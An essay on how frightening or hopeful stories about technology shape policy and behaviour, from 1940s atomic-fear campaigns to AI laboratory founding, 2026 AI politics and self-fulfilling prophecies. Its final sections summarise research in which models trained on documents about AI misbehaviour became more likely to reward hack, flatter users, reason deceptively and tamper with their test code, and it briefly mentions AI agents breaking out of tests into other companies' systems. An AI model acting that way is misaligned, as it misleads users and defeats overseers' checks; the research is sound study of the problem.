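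In *Fallout* (1998), the historian Paul Boyer describes how scientists and magazine editors tried to frighten the public about atomic weapons. The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." A *Reader's Digest* article described an imaginary radioactive mist that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks. An editor at the magazine asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to help with a similar article. The editor wanted it to be as sensational as the facts allowed, including facts "which could be true". The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago told one speaker to scare the audience a little and "incidentally" teach them some science.

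The speakers always ended by asking for support for international control, and thousands of people studied the plan and wrote to Congress, but the campaign achieved very little. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In January 1950, President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, with overwhelming public support.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, concluded in 1951 that it had been worse than a failure. He thought it had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that diplomacy was the best way to escape it. Boyer agrees and argues that the arms race and the hysterical anti-Soviet mood of those years were rooted in the terror the scientists had cultivated.

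Witte's theory of fear appeals plausibly explains this. Frightened people look for a remedy they think will work, and in 1950 they could choose between a treaty and more bombs. Only the treaty required Stalin's cooperation. People frightened of superintelligence today have a similar choice. They may want a treaty with China, or they may want their own country to build superintelligence first.

Boyer shows convincingly that the scientists failed to get what they wanted, but he has much weaker evidence that they contributed to the arms race. Americans were already afraid in August 1945, before the campaign began. Boyer also cites Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria as reasons the scientists lost influence, and either could have led Americans to want more bombs even without the scientists' frightening speeches. Elsewhere he says only that the campaign "probably" increased support for stockpiling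 weapons, which is about as much as the evidence allows.

Fear worked better against nuclear tests. In the 1950s, scientists warned that the tests were spreading strontium 90, a radioactive substance that causes cancer and was turning up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Boyer thinks the resulting fear played a crucial role in the treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. This danger had an obvious and fairly easy remedy, since governments could stop the fallout and keep their weapons. The arms race continued after the treaty.

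In the early 1980s, activists again used frightening pictures of nuclear war, this time to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. President Reagan undercut them in March 1983 by proposing a shield against missiles, soon nicknamed "Star Wars". He offered people who feared nuclear war a different remedy, a military project costing billions of dollars, and the activists could not control which remedy those people supported.

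Boyer argues that hopeful stories also helped the arms race. While the American government stockpiled bombs, officials and journalists promised atomic transport, cures for cancer and weather control. Boyer thinks these promises muted dissent and drew attention away from the weapons. One of the most enthusiastic speakers was David Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had warned in 1947 that "Fear is an unreliable ally".

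Scientists who advised the government instead of campaigning publicly may not have done better. The Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) describes a book by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that an elite group of arms control advisers ended up protecting the existing system and ruling out more radical change.

### AI laboratories founded out of fear

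Sam Altman had the atomic bomb in mind when he proposed what became OpenAI. On 25 May 2015, he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes the email in its collection from the records of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and they co-founded OpenAI with others that year.

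Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks seriously. Musk told the jury that he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. If his account is right, Page's prediction of utopia alarmed him at least as much as any dystopia did.

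OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented the company's success. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The old emails are better evidence than the testimony, because the people who wrote them weren't yet trying to win a lawsuit. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepmMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk as writing that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another 2016 email, published by OpenAI (2024), he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to work with "a high sense of urgency".

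In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, agreed and proposed adding a for-profit company from 2018. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it for becoming too commercial, so it had a reason to pick emails that showed him favouring the change.

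The founders soon began to fear each other as well. In September 2017, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They agreed with him that the head of DeepMind might create one, but pointed out that the company structure under discussion would let Musk do it too. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

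These emails show that the founders used the fear of a rival's AI as an argument among themselves, not just in public. The founders had probably also encountered the best-known warning of the time, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman both read the book and met Bostrom in 2015.

But Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man whose help he wanted, and may have chosen an argument he knew Musk would like. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. So fear was probably one of several motives, and we can't tell from the emails whether Google would have developed AI more slowly without a new competitor.

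A warning about AI doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to build it. Altman also needed the premise that somebody would build it regardless, and Anthropic uses the same premise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier. Anthropic wrote this about five years after its founding, so it is better evidence of how the company justifies itself now than of why it began. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban because they don't think superintelligence is inevitable. Authors who don't want their warnings to encourage a race therefore have to convince readers that stopping is possible.

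### Does talk of doom sell AI?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. He accepts that the risks may be real and doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

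Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes the broader charge that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. People who believe the myth also believe that only these men can judge how dangerous the inventions are. Ball complains that when Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger issued their warnings in September 2026, journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best.

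Ball's complaint about expertise is reasonable. Being able to train an AI system doesn't make someone an authority on treaties, economics or what a government would do in a crisis. But the industry didn't invent the story. Ball mentions that Bostrom and Stephen Hawking were giving such warnings years ago, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, but they want to shut down the industry's main project.

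Coxon had already resigned from Anthropic when he wrote that the warning was not "a marketing stunt". *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that his post had 142 million views and describes the AI laboratories as "in full panic" about public opinion. The companies feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Within about a day and a half, Senator Chris Murphy had accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said that guardrails were needed.

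The companies' opponents have also used the warnings in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (November 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The stories clearly played a part in this case, because the plaintiffs cite them, but the plaintiffs might still have sued on other grounds without them.

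Serazio could answer that investors and voters are different audiences, so the same warning might persuade an investor that AI will be worth trillions and persuade a senator to regulate it. That is possible, but it makes the charge harder to test. If doom talk sells AI to investors, companies that warn about extinction should raise money on better terms than equally capable companies that don't. If it sells AI to customers, it should appear in advertisements. Serazio studied more than 70 recent AI commercials, and the themes he reports include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Other commercials suggest letting AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies seem to prefer a modest utopia when they advertise to customers.

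### Three visions of AI and government policy

Stories about the future may also influence governments by shaping what officials take for granted. The scholar Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed" vision of a desirable future that science and technology would make possible. Unlike a single novel, a belief that AI will make the nation great can become an imaginary if ministries, universities and companies organise their work around it.

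In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three visions of AI, using one text for each: *The Problem* by MIRI, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised people. The last column of the table gives a policy they connect with each vision.

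| Text | Future it describes | What its authors want | Related policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence wipes out humanity | An international "off switch" | Work on catastrophic risks at Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Andreessen | Technology and markets bring abundance | Little or no regulation | President Trump's 2025 order to remove barriers to AI |
| DAIR | AI entrenches inequality unless communities resist | Community control and the right to refuse harmful systems | The European Union's AI Act |

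Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the solution each text proposes, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. For example, an official who sees only a choice between a global ban and extinction may not think of smaller measures, such as inspecting how hospitals use AI.

Their charge of determinism is partly unfair. MIRI asks governments to stop superintelligence because it thinks they can, and DAIR asks communities to resist for the same reason. Someone can warn about what will happen if nobody acts without believing that the future is fixed. The charge that these texts narrow the options is stronger, since an author can describe two possible futures and still leave out all the others.

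The comparison also doesn't establish that the visions caused the policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before DAIR existed, and the British institute is older than the MIRI text. Those texts can't have caused the policies, though the wider ideas behind them might have.

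Andreessen published his manifesto before Trump's order and supported Trump in the 2024 election. But as a rich supporter, he could have asked for less regulation without writing about utopia. To separate the effect of his vision from that of his money and contacts, researchers would need drafts of the order or interviews with the people who wrote it.

### China and the United States in autumn 2026

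In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. In LessWrong's "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

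That month, China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (November 2026). Officials had presumably been preparing the 3 November announcement for some time, so the essay more likely reflected a change in official thinking than caused one. That change may owe more to events than to stories, since AI agents had by then broken out of tests and into other companies' systems.

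President Trump changed his tone several times. On 14 September, less than a week after Coxon's post, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...", September 2026). On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, "Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...", October 2026). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, "Trump says AI risks can be managed...", November 2026). But on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026).

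So the warnings may have persuaded Trump that he has to address AI, but he hasn't accepted the remedy that most people who warn about extinction want. His remark about China resembles the American public's preference in 1950 for more bombs.

Members of Congress have been more willing to regulate. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Their sponsors had plenty of reasons to act besides stories about extinction, including the break-in at Hugging Face that July and voters' anger about data centres. VandeHei and Allen quote Representative Don Beyer saying he hoped "warnings like these" would help his colleagues see the need for broad action. This is decent evidence that he considered the warnings useful, but he already wanted regulation and was talking about persuading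 others.

### Savings, degrees and violence

Some people have changed their lives because of what they expect from AI. In The Atlantic's "The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier" (August 2025), Nate Soares says he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Forbes's "Fear Of Super Intelligent AI Is Driving Harvard And MIT Students To Drop Out" (August 2025) describes a student who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for an AI safety organisation.

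Believing in a coming utopia can lead to the same advice about money. In January 2026, Musk said on a podcast that people needn't save for retirement, because AI and robots would make everyone so rich that savings wouldn't matter. Both pieces of advice make sense only for someone very confident in the prediction. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade still has a 90% chance of growing older and needing an income, and even if AI produces great wealth, she can't be sure of getting a share.

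The people in these cases gave their own reasons, which is better evidence than a correlation but not conclusive. The student, for example, may also have found the new job more interesting than her degree. A handful of interviews also can't show how common such decisions are, because journalists look for people with striking stories. Most people who worry about AI probably go on saving and studying much as before.

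Violence is rarer, and linking it to these stories requires more careful evidence. In April 2026, federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attacking Altman's house in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail. They said he had been carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. If these allegations are true, fear of AI was probably part of his motive. But the document wouldn't show which warnings he had read or whether he would have become violent over something else.

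People who worry about AI risk also act for other reasons. The Associated Press has linked a group called the Zizians, some of whose members worried about dangerous AI, to six deaths. The dead include a landlord, a couple in Pennsylvania and a border patrol agent, and fear of superintelligence doesn't obviously explain why anyone would kill them.

Writers who warn of extinction can say what they want people to do, even though they can't control every reader. A private attack wouldn't bring about the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and would probably make politicians less willing to listen to the ban's supporters.

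### Stories that help to make themselves true

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Customers hear that the bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, which makes it fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Sociologists have since studied how expectations affect new technologies. In "The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology" (2006), Borup, Brown and colleagues describe how promises attract money and allies before a technology exists, and how researchers then feel obliged to keep them. A common example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies came to use the prediction as a schedule, partly because each expected its competitors to keep to it.

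Something similar may be happening with AI. In a 2022 study described by Oldenburg and Papyshev, Bareis and Katzenbach examined policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that such promises lock governments in, because a government that has invested in AI needs a return. The belief that somebody will build superintelligence anyway could come true in the same way, if enough companies and governments believe it and hurry as a result.

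But expectations aren't enough on their own. Many Americans in the 1950s expected atomic power to transform transport, but atomic cars never came into use. Moore's law also depended on engineers being able to make smaller components.

Stories about hostile machines could also help make themselves come true through AI training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including these stories, and a model acting as an AI system might reproduce the behaviour they describe. The researcher Alex Turner argued in "Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models" (2025) that developers should take this possibility seriously and test it.

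Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had already found some evidence. In "Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking" (2025), they trained models on invented documents about "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Some documents described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and others described it as not prone to it. None showed how to do it. Models trained on the first kind became somewhat more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to tamper with the code that tested their work. Standard further training removed the most severe behaviour.

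Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a more direct test in "Alignment Pretraining" (2026). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training shrank these differences but didn't eliminate them.

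Because the researchers controlled the training text, this experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the history of OpenAI or the arms race. But it doesn't show that a particular story such as *AI 2027* makes real systems more dangerous. The models were small by current standards, the researchers wrote the extra documents for the experiment, and choosing an action in a written test isn't the same as taking it. A published novel is also a tiny part of what a large model trains on.

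The results are not a good reason to stop writing about dangerous AI, since voters and governments would lose the warnings too. Developers can instead leave some of these texts out of the training data or add many more about AI systems that behave well. Leaving texts out has a drawback, because a model may need to know how AI can go wrong to help researchers prevent it. The large improvement came from adding good examples, which avoids this problem.
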